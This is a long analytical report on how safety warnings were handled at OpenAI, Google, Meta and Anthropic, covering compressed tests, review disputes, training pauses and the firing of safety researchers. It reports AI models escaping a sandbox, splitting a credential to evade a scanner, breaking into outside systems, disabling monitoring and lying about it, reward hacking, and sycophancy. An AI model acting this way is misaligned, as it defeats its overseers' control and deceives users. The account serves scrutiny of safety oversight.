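The Times article allows a rough comparison between warnings that threatened a launch and warnings that didn't. Outside security researchers, some of whom gave their names, also found OpenAI slow to respond, although their findings were not tied to any model's launch date.

In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to find a way into its systems, which could have given them full access to employees' Slack conversations. OpenAI at first objected to their methods, and its chief information security officer wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

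In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that exposed a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report made no progress in OpenAI's official reporting programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted friends at the company and the same security chief. They were all responsive, he said, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

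These cases weaken the inference from the emails a little. If OpenAI also mishandled warnings that didn't threaten a launch, the monitoring concern may have run into trouble partly because the company's security operation couldn't keep up with its growth. But two outside reports are a small sample, and the employees did cite the release date in their reply. Wardle's experience also suggests that personal contacts mattered at OpenAI, which would put a junior tester who knows only her team lead at a disadvantage.

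### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its newest model, in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the checks for catastrophic risk into a single week despite complaints from employees. Three unnamed people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

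The company's account agrees on the main facts. A member of its preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the testing took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He said that a week was enough to complete it, but called it "not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", would allow more time in future, and had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* gives the example of the voice feature, which OpenAI had put off until the autumn. OpenAI's leaders were evidently willing to delay part of a product while keeping the launch date.

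The preparedness team had expected the problem. In April its representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, agreed on a "fallback plan". If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

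The fallback plan was a good idea. A tester who finds something alarming normally has to ask to delay the launch, which sets her against everyone who has planned around the date. Here she would only have had to ask for a different version of the model, which a sponsor would find much easier to accept because the party could still have gone ahead.

But the plan covered only an alarming result, and a rushed test is more likely to produce an unclear one. The hypothetical model that turned off its log in nine of 200 runs might well have counted as not alarming, or not yet alarming, and the week would have ended before anyone could run it another 2,000 times. The Post does not report who would have decided what was alarming enough.

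The pressure again affected the first point and, to some extent, the fourth, the decision itself, because the advisory group had so little time. The case for a sponsor's influence is somewhat stronger than with the 2026 emails, because three people attributed the date to OpenAI's leaders and a company representative admitted the effect on the tests. It is still unknown which leader chose the date, or whether anyone asked to move it and was refused. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so their complaint was about the process, and the model's later record can't show whether it was justified.

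### Disputes over whether GPT-4 needed approval

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described its work in a document that AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023. The two companies agreed on thresholds of capability, and a model that reached one of them was supposed to get a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". So every new version called for a scoping decision. This is the third of the five points, and reports and testimony describe three occasions when something went wrong there. (The safety board is a different body from OpenAI's board of directors, whose members appear below as directors.)

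Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's team on readiness for very advanced AI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said the model itself was not a huge risk, but she objected because she thought companies needed to get used to following their safety processes before the technology became more powerful.

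The complaint had surfaced two years earlier through Kokotajlo, one of the insiders behind The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the claim at that stage was only that "some employees believed" it had happened. Microsoft denied it but reportedly changed its position later. Microsoft's 2023 document lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed, which is compatible with Campbell's testimony if the review came after the test in India.

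The India test was not a typical case of sponsorship, because the push to deploy came from a partner company. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and wanted to improve its own search engine. It was also one of the two companies that had set up the joint safety board. According to Campbell, the board's rules did not stop Microsoft from deploying first and getting the review later.

A second dispute was about changes to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors also did not hear about the India test from Altman. According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be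 Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Hagey based her account on dozens of interviews with insiders.

If Hagey is right, the sponsor's account misled the directors. They could have asked to see the safety board's approvals, and one of them eventually found out. Until then, they relied on the chief executive's word that specialists had reviewed three changes and were satisfied.

### Murati's testimony

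The third dispute is the best documented, because Murati described it under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, and on 6 May 2026 the court played a recording of Murati's deposition. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

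She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she sent the model to the safety board. The model got its review, so the warning worked in this case. As a senior executive, she could check what the chief executive had told her and had the authority to correct the error. A tester five levels down could not have done that, and probably wouldn't have heard the claim about the legal department.

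Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one. That sounds like the same model Murati described, and if so, the claim contradicts her account. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo made the claim while questioning David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Schizer was there to give an opinion on facts that Molo hoped to prove, so his answers don't help to establish them. Murati's sworn account of her own actions is better evidence.

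Murati's account is open to question because she went on to found a company that competes with OpenAI. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the directors fired him in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and she described her criticism as "completely management related". Someone trying to destroy Altman would be unlikely to add that. Altman denied under cross-examination that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, but this answers only the general accusation. On the particular point, he may have misunderstood the lawyers or heard what he wanted to hear, and Murati's evidence that two colleagues told her different things doesn't establish what he believed.

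This case is still the clearest public example of a sponsor acting on a scoping decision, because a named witness says the chief executive himself told her that a model could skip its review. Nobody has testified that he wanted to save time on the launch, so his stake in the model has to be inferred from his job.

### How much the directors knew

Directors can't correct a scoping decision they never hear about, and several of OpenAI's former directors have said they were told very little. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch "on Twitter", as Fortune (2024) reports. Tasha McCauley, another former director, said at the trial that they had not been at all confident that they were getting the information they needed to make informed decisions. Shivon Zilis, a third, said that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was launched without anyone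 telling them. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony deserves some caution, but it matches Toner's account from two years earlier.

The reviews were not necessarily thorough, either. Toner testified that there is no settled way to test such models for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's running coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Even if every version of GPT-4 had gone to the safety board on time, a dangerous one might have passed its review.

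### The edited risk evaluation of Google's Bard

The Bard case is about the second point, the wording of a report. Google opened Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to the public on 21 March 2023. Grant and Weise (2023), in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, reported that two reviewers had recommended against releasing it that month. According to two unnamed people familiar with the process, Jen Gennai, the director of the group that reviewed Google's AI products, edited their risk evaluation, removing the recommendation and playing down the dangers.

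Gennai gave the Times a different account of the edits. She said that because Bard was being released as an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She also said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the document and added risks the reviewers had missed. She later told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from research, product and business, who approved a limited launch.

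Both sides could be describing the document accurately. An editor can lengthen the list of risks and still weaken the evaluation by deleting the advice to senior people not to launch. A busy reader will remember that advice better than another item on a long list. Publishing both drafts could settle much of the argument, but Google hasn't done so.

Gennai's point about experiments is worth considering, because a company may sensibly want reviewers to describe risks and executives to weigh them. But under her rule, calling a product an experiment changed what reviewers could say about it, and the people who wanted to launch it presumably had some influence over what to call it. If it was called an experiment, senior leaders would have received no advice against releasing it, so their approval would not have counted as an override.

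The person who changed the wording ran the review. She was not Bard's sponsor, as far as anyone has reported, and her group had some distance from the product. The evidence that a sponsor influenced the change is circumstantial, mainly Google's hurry to answer ChatGPT and the presence of product and business leaders in the group that decided. Neither article shows that any of those leaders asked her to change anything. She may have edited the evaluation because she thought it was wrong, or because she knew what her superiors hoped to read.

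### Testers who felt that something was off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and within days users complained that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, and it can be dangerous, for instance when a model encourages someone's delusions or reckless plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained itself a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

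Before the launch, the update had done well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among the checks that could hold up a release. The company launched the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the figures are good.

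The decision-makers' reasons are clearer in this case than in any of the others. They heard the concern and had grounds for rejecting it, so what happened at the fourth point was closer to ordinary disagreement than to suppression, though they turned out to be wrong. OpenAI doesn't name the people who decided, and its account contains no sign of a sponsor pressuring anyone. But that account is the company's own, written during a public embarrassment, and the testers might describe events differently.

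The episode shows how a weakly stated concern can fail to stop a launch even when no sponsor is involved. At first, a good tester can often say only that "it feels off." Turning that impression into a number takes time and a new test, and the team that wants to launch already has its numbers. A sponsor in that meeting could get past the concern without dismissing the testers, just by asking what they had measured.

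### Meta's companion chatbots

A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general over the safety of children on Meta's services also exposed a dispute inside the company. Meta had released chatbots in early 2024 that could act as companions, including romantic ones. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages, filed in court by the state, in which members of Meta's safety staff objected, especially to romantic or sexual conversations that involved minors.

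In one exchange from March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, saying that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had made the decision. According to other messages, Zuckerberg wanted some limits, including a block on explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta replied that the state was selecting documents to give a false picture.

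The decision-makers seem to have heard this concern undiluted and overruled it, so the fourth point is the relevant one. This case also comes closest to identifying a sponsor, since the employee's message ties the refusal to Zuckerberg. But the message is second-hand, and the filing that Reuters described contained nothing Zuckerberg had written himself. He may have considered parental controls and rejected them, or the group's leaders may have exaggerated a more general remark of his to win an argument. Safety staff would have had trouble telling which, because very few of them could ask him.

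The messages are strong evidence in that employees wrote them to each other at the time, with no thought of a court. But the state chose which ones to file while trying to win a case, which weakens the evidence. The harm at issue also differs from the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, although a warning about either has to get past the same executives.

### The cases that nobody reports

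These cases are a poor sample of what happens inside AI companies, because a warning tends to become public when there is a disaster, a court case or an employee angry enough to call a reporter. The public learned of the monitoring emails after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. Without that attack, the two employees might have sent the same emails and got the same reply, and the Times would probably have had no story. The disputes over GPT-4 became public through the firing of a chief executive and a lawsuit, and Meta's messages through another lawsuit.

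The public rarely hears about successes that happen quietly, such as when a tester reports a problem and the project's head gives her two more weeks. Murati's check on the legal advice was a success of this kind, and it became public only because Musk sued over something else. There could be hundreds like it. The successes that do become public may not be typical, because companies have an interest in publicising them.

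Cases in which a warning is dropped and no one notices any harm are at least as hard to detect. A team lead may leave a finding out of a slide because the launch is days away, and even the tester who reported it may never learn what happened to it.

Nobody can tell from these cases how often a sponsor stops a warning, or whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. The number of newspaper stories about a company depends partly on how many unhappy employees it has and how many people are suing it.

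## Reported cases in which a company held back its own model

Senior backing does not always prevent a company from holding back a model. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted training, suspended a model's use or postponed a release more than once, and some of these stops delayed them by weeks while competition was close. These cases are the best public evidence that a safety warning can override a deadline, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can overrule a sponsor, because the executives who defended the biggest stops also had the most to gain from the models.

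### The model OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. In tests the model was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the head of safety. These findings resemble the invented finding about the model that turned off its log and didn't mention doing so in its summary.

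Anyone who wanted to launch the new model could point out that it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and gave up less often. But a model that gives up less often is also more likely to push past a limit, and Jain described the problem as a trade-off. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise, made after the sycophantic update of 2025, to let behavioural problems block a launch.

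The press accounts quote Jain but don't report who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group gave any advice. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he designated presumably approved the decision.

Holding back the model was probably a modest sacrifice for OpenAI, since a sponsor can give up one model more easily when three others have just come out. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, that OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and that a spokesperson promised others soon. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI also hoped to build later models on the same base. By 18 November the company was describing the episode as a delay, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

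### OpenAI's pauses in training

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. Following its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI suspended internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's president,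 Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total cost. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts put the computing bill for investigating the Hugging Face break-in at between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, and the lost time probably hurt it more.

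OpenAI gave two accounts of why it slowed down. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it also named the break-in as one of two developments behind the slowdown, and wrote that immediately afterwards it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. The finding about Astra came later, so it can't explain that first stop.

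In the week of 21 September OpenAI paused again, suspending any training, testing or other use of its most capable models that involved tools. It did so after an agent got through a gap in the network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. Beaumont also connects the pause with agents that had visited government websites without authorisation. OpenAI set no date for resuming, saying it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It described GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved days later, as a separate case.

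### The long-running model that left its sandbox

OpenAI had suspended a model before the Hugging Face attack. The model could work on one problem for very long periods, and staff had limited access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave the model a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub.

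In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private answers. A scanner blocked its command because it contained a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had caught none of this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then let a limited group use the model again. The account omits the length of the pause and the name of whoever ordered it.

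Stopping the model worked, but OpenAI did not apply the lesson widely enough. By 20 July, staff had been using the model under the new monitor for several weeks, so the monitor was probably running when other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. At the time of the attack, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools.

### Anthropic's stops, before and after its incidents

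The first two times Anthropic held back a model in 2026, no one outside the company knew of a problem yet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and it was earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training.

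In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, for about a month. Staff were producing environments faster than anyone could vet them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach it to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and required each one to pass a new review before it could be used again.

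The same spring, its security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming its old work.

The third stop followed incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July and then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman.

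While it was dealing with those incidents, Anthropic publicly maintained on 14 August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On 31 August it revealed the pause in higher-risk training, which may well have been under way two weeks earlier. The statements are compatible, since suspending some training environments is a smaller step than pausing a model, but few readers of the first would have expected the second.

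On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed from November to January the pre-training of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Mathur reports that Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. More than 100 additional employees moved to safety and security projects.

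Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". However, the company had kept releasing updates to its Mythos and Fable models that autumn.

| Stop in 2026 | Who or what raised the concern | Who decided | Length | Cost | Timing |
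|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rolls back training, February | Signs of cheating in the training run | Unnamed | Three days of training discarded | Three days' work | Before any known harm |
| Anthropic freezes training environments, April | Faulty environments and a backlog of reviews | Unnamed | About a month | Owners had to test and repair their environments | Before outsiders knew of an incident |
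| OpenAI suspends its long-running model | Monitoring of internal use | Unnamed | Undisclosed | Staff lost access | After the GitHub post, before the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI slows Astra and other training, August | OpenAI's tests of Astra, and the Hugging Face attack | Unnamed; Altman and the chief scientist defended it | Two weeks for most of the affected training; longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" | After the attack was public |
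| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training, summer | A search of old test records | Unnamed | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Undisclosed | After the break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | An agent that got past network restrictions | Unnamed | Open-ended | Undisclosed | After several public incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's researchers | Unnamed; Jain explained it | No new date | A missed October launch | Before release, after incidents with other models |
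| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | Higher internal standards, according to Amodei | Unnamed; Amodei announced it | At least six weeks | "Costly delays" and more than 100 staff moved | Before training, after incidents with other models |

### Rules, second thoughts or outside pressure

Written rules best explain the slowdown on Astra. The concern arose from OpenAI's own tests, outsiders could not have known how well an unreleased model could hack, and the framework specified what to do next. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, wrote the new security requirements and judged that it had met them. Halfway through, it announced that it was rewriting the framework.

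The rules worked less well in other cases. OpenAI's tests missed the long-running model's behaviour. Anthropic has admitted that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its incidents. Its human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some training environments that automatic monitors flagged. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, so the November delay looks more like a choice than something a rule required.

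The leaders may have changed their minds. More than 1,100 employees of four AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

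Statements like these are weak evidence, because executives who had given in to pressure would probably say the same things. Giving something up before outsiders ask for it is stronger evidence. Anthropic did this when it made its stops in February and April, although the only account of them is its own, published when it badly needed to reassure people.

The argument that outside pressure led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra rests mostly on timing. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and in the same week as a Senate hearing on rogue agents. Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. But OpenAI's developer conference also opened the day after the announcement, and it would have been an excellent place to promote a new model. OpenAI could have shelved the model because of the tests and still timed the announcement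 for political reasons.

Anthropic faced competing pressures in November. Lawmakers wanted more oversight, but the company had raised $81 billion from new shareholders on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the time Amodei announced the delay. After that fall, investors were unlikely to want the model delayed.

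An outside incident can also supply information that a company's own procedures missed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed a failure. It might have wanted to stop earlier if it had known what they contained. Acting on such information is different from giving in to a senator, although both look like reactions to events.

Pressure from staff doesn't fit neatly into any of these explanations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had already lost its previous head of safety systems and several others who worked on safety or ethics. A pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI suggested that the pauses were a success for the letter. Several hundred researchers can threaten a launch by resigning in a way that a single tester can't.

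No single explanation covers all eight stops. The framework mattered in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public record doesn't show what was decisive. Incidents clearly prompted Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's in September, while Amodei's own judgement is the most likely reason for the November delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

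### Stopping with the sponsor or against the sponsor

When a sponsor orders or accepts a stop, that shows the sponsor could be persuaded on that occasion. It doesn't show whether anyone else could have forced a stop if the sponsor had wanted to continue.

None of these models has a publicly named sponsor, but Altman and Amodei are the most likely candidates. Altman normally makes the final decision at OpenAI. He promoted Astra at its launch as a "new capability level" and defended the August pause. Amodei shares the final decision at Anthropic and announced the November delay himself. No report says that Altman, Amodei or Brockman opposed a pause or delay and was overruled.

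A stop ordered by the sponsor can protect the public as well as any other kind, as long as the sponsor stays worried. But a sponsor who can order a stop can usually lift it too. OpenAI decided when to restart its largest training run without needing any outside body to agree.

There are hints that less senior sponsors can lose. The people who owned Anthropic's training environments had to get them recertified during the April freeze, whether or not they thought it necessary. But Anthropic's leaders must at least have tolerated the freeze, so it shows only that a review team can stop a project when the company's leaders support it. Murati went against the more powerful Altman when she sent a model to the joint safety board despite what he had told her, but this led to a review and did not halt the model.

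OpenAI's new alert procedure could produce better evidence of whether safety staff can stop work against its sponsor's wishes. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent message. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Suppose a safety engineer used this rule to halt the company's largest training run, and the head of research demanded that it restart. If the run stayed off until the safety team was satisfied, the logs would be evidence that safety staff have this power. They would show only that safety staff can interrupt work if the head of research could restart the run a few hours later without the safety team's agreement.

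The invented example of the model that turned off its log could provide a similar test for a release. Suppose the vice-president who sponsors the model has argued in writing for launching on 1 October. The review body reads the full finding and advises waiting for the 2,000 extra runs. She disagrees, and the chief executive takes her side. The board's safety committee blocks the launch anyway, while no journalist, regulator or customer knows about the problem. In November, the vice-president still thinks the committee is wrong, the model is still unreleased, and the tester still has her job and access to models.

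Dated documents would be essential, because people tend to remember having had doubts after a launch is cancelled. If the vice-president had changed her mind the night before the committee met, the case would be much weaker evidence, but the announcement might read the same.

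## What staff report about raising concerns, and how they are protected

Employees are best placed to see a sponsor interfere with a warning, and an unusual number of them spoke publicly in the autumn of 2026. Few said that someone had blocked a warning of their own. Most talked about the pace of work, whether their employers could control what they were building, or what had happened to colleagues.

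### The man who oversaw the safety reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the end of September and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. During his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. His main criticism, quoted in The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, is that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

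David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, objected to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and fixing problems as they appear. In an NPR interview, published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. He wanted AI companies to run like airports or nuclear plants, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In his essay, excerpted in thezvi, he said that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

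This is a general complaint about culture. In the interview and the published extracts, Robinson doesn't describe a finding that someone told him to tone down, or a launch that went ahead over his objections. If sponsors had regularly softened the safety reports, he should have noticed. But he may feel bound by confidentiality, and he saw the evidence late. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his team as a go-between for the model builders and the public, and notes that he is not a programmer. If a team lead had left the nine runs with the disabled log out of her write-up, Robinson might never have known about them.

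Robinson's reason for leaving is more relevant to escalation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible. An employee can be entitled to raise a concern and still find that nobody has time to discuss it. Whoever sets the launch dates is partly responsible, but Robinson's published remarks don't identify anyone.

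He wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", as quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, he had posted in September that OpenAI was changing "significantly by the day", though he didn't know whether it was changing fast enough. OpenAI responded to the essay by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both that summer and autumn. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment as a "massive success". He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, releasing models step by step is how the company will have found out.

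### Three dismissals on 1 October

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. The investigation that led to the firings reportedly began with a September news article about Astra, whose design was said to improve performance while hiding more of the model's reasoning. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

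Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, reports that security staff then asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set their chats with the outside researcher to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. All three deny being the source of the article.

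They also say that OpenAI gave them different and rather vague reasons. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in his post, which is reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). The company told Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers.

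On 9 October OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. It said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in an open letter the day before. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement, which includes the sentence "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the details of the breach.

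### What happened to the researchers' own concern

The three had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' thinking. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, which a person or a program can read to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs do more of this work in a form that nobody can read. The researchers wanted the whole industry to commit to keeping the reasoning readable, since a company that did so alone might fall behind.

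The researchers' concern reached OpenAI's leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they dealt with outside parties "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed about the need for an industry-wide commitment. But OpenAI had released Astra in September, even though, as Koch and his co-authors point out, its own documentation describes the model as harder to monitor. So the decision-makers heard the concern, accepted it in principle and released the model anyway. OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring during a task, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This is very close to what the invented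 tester found.

Nobody has reported whether the three asked OpenAI to delay Astra, or who inside the company argued for its design, so the dismissals can't be traced to a sponsor of the model. According to Korbak, the head of safety, not a product team, told him that the company no longer trusted him.

### Was it retaliation?

Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for his warnings about monitoring. The circumstances give this some support. All three had publicly criticised their own employer or the industry's course, and two had helped investigate the company's worst incident. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thought the reported reasons were probably a pretext because they were so weak and differed so much from person to person.

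There is also good evidence, some of it from the researchers themselves, that criticism alone did not get people fired at OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to write so. In their open letter, the three researchers recalled that until their dismissal they could disagree openly and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. Wang had signed the letter calling for a way to slow AI development, but OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed it and kept his job.

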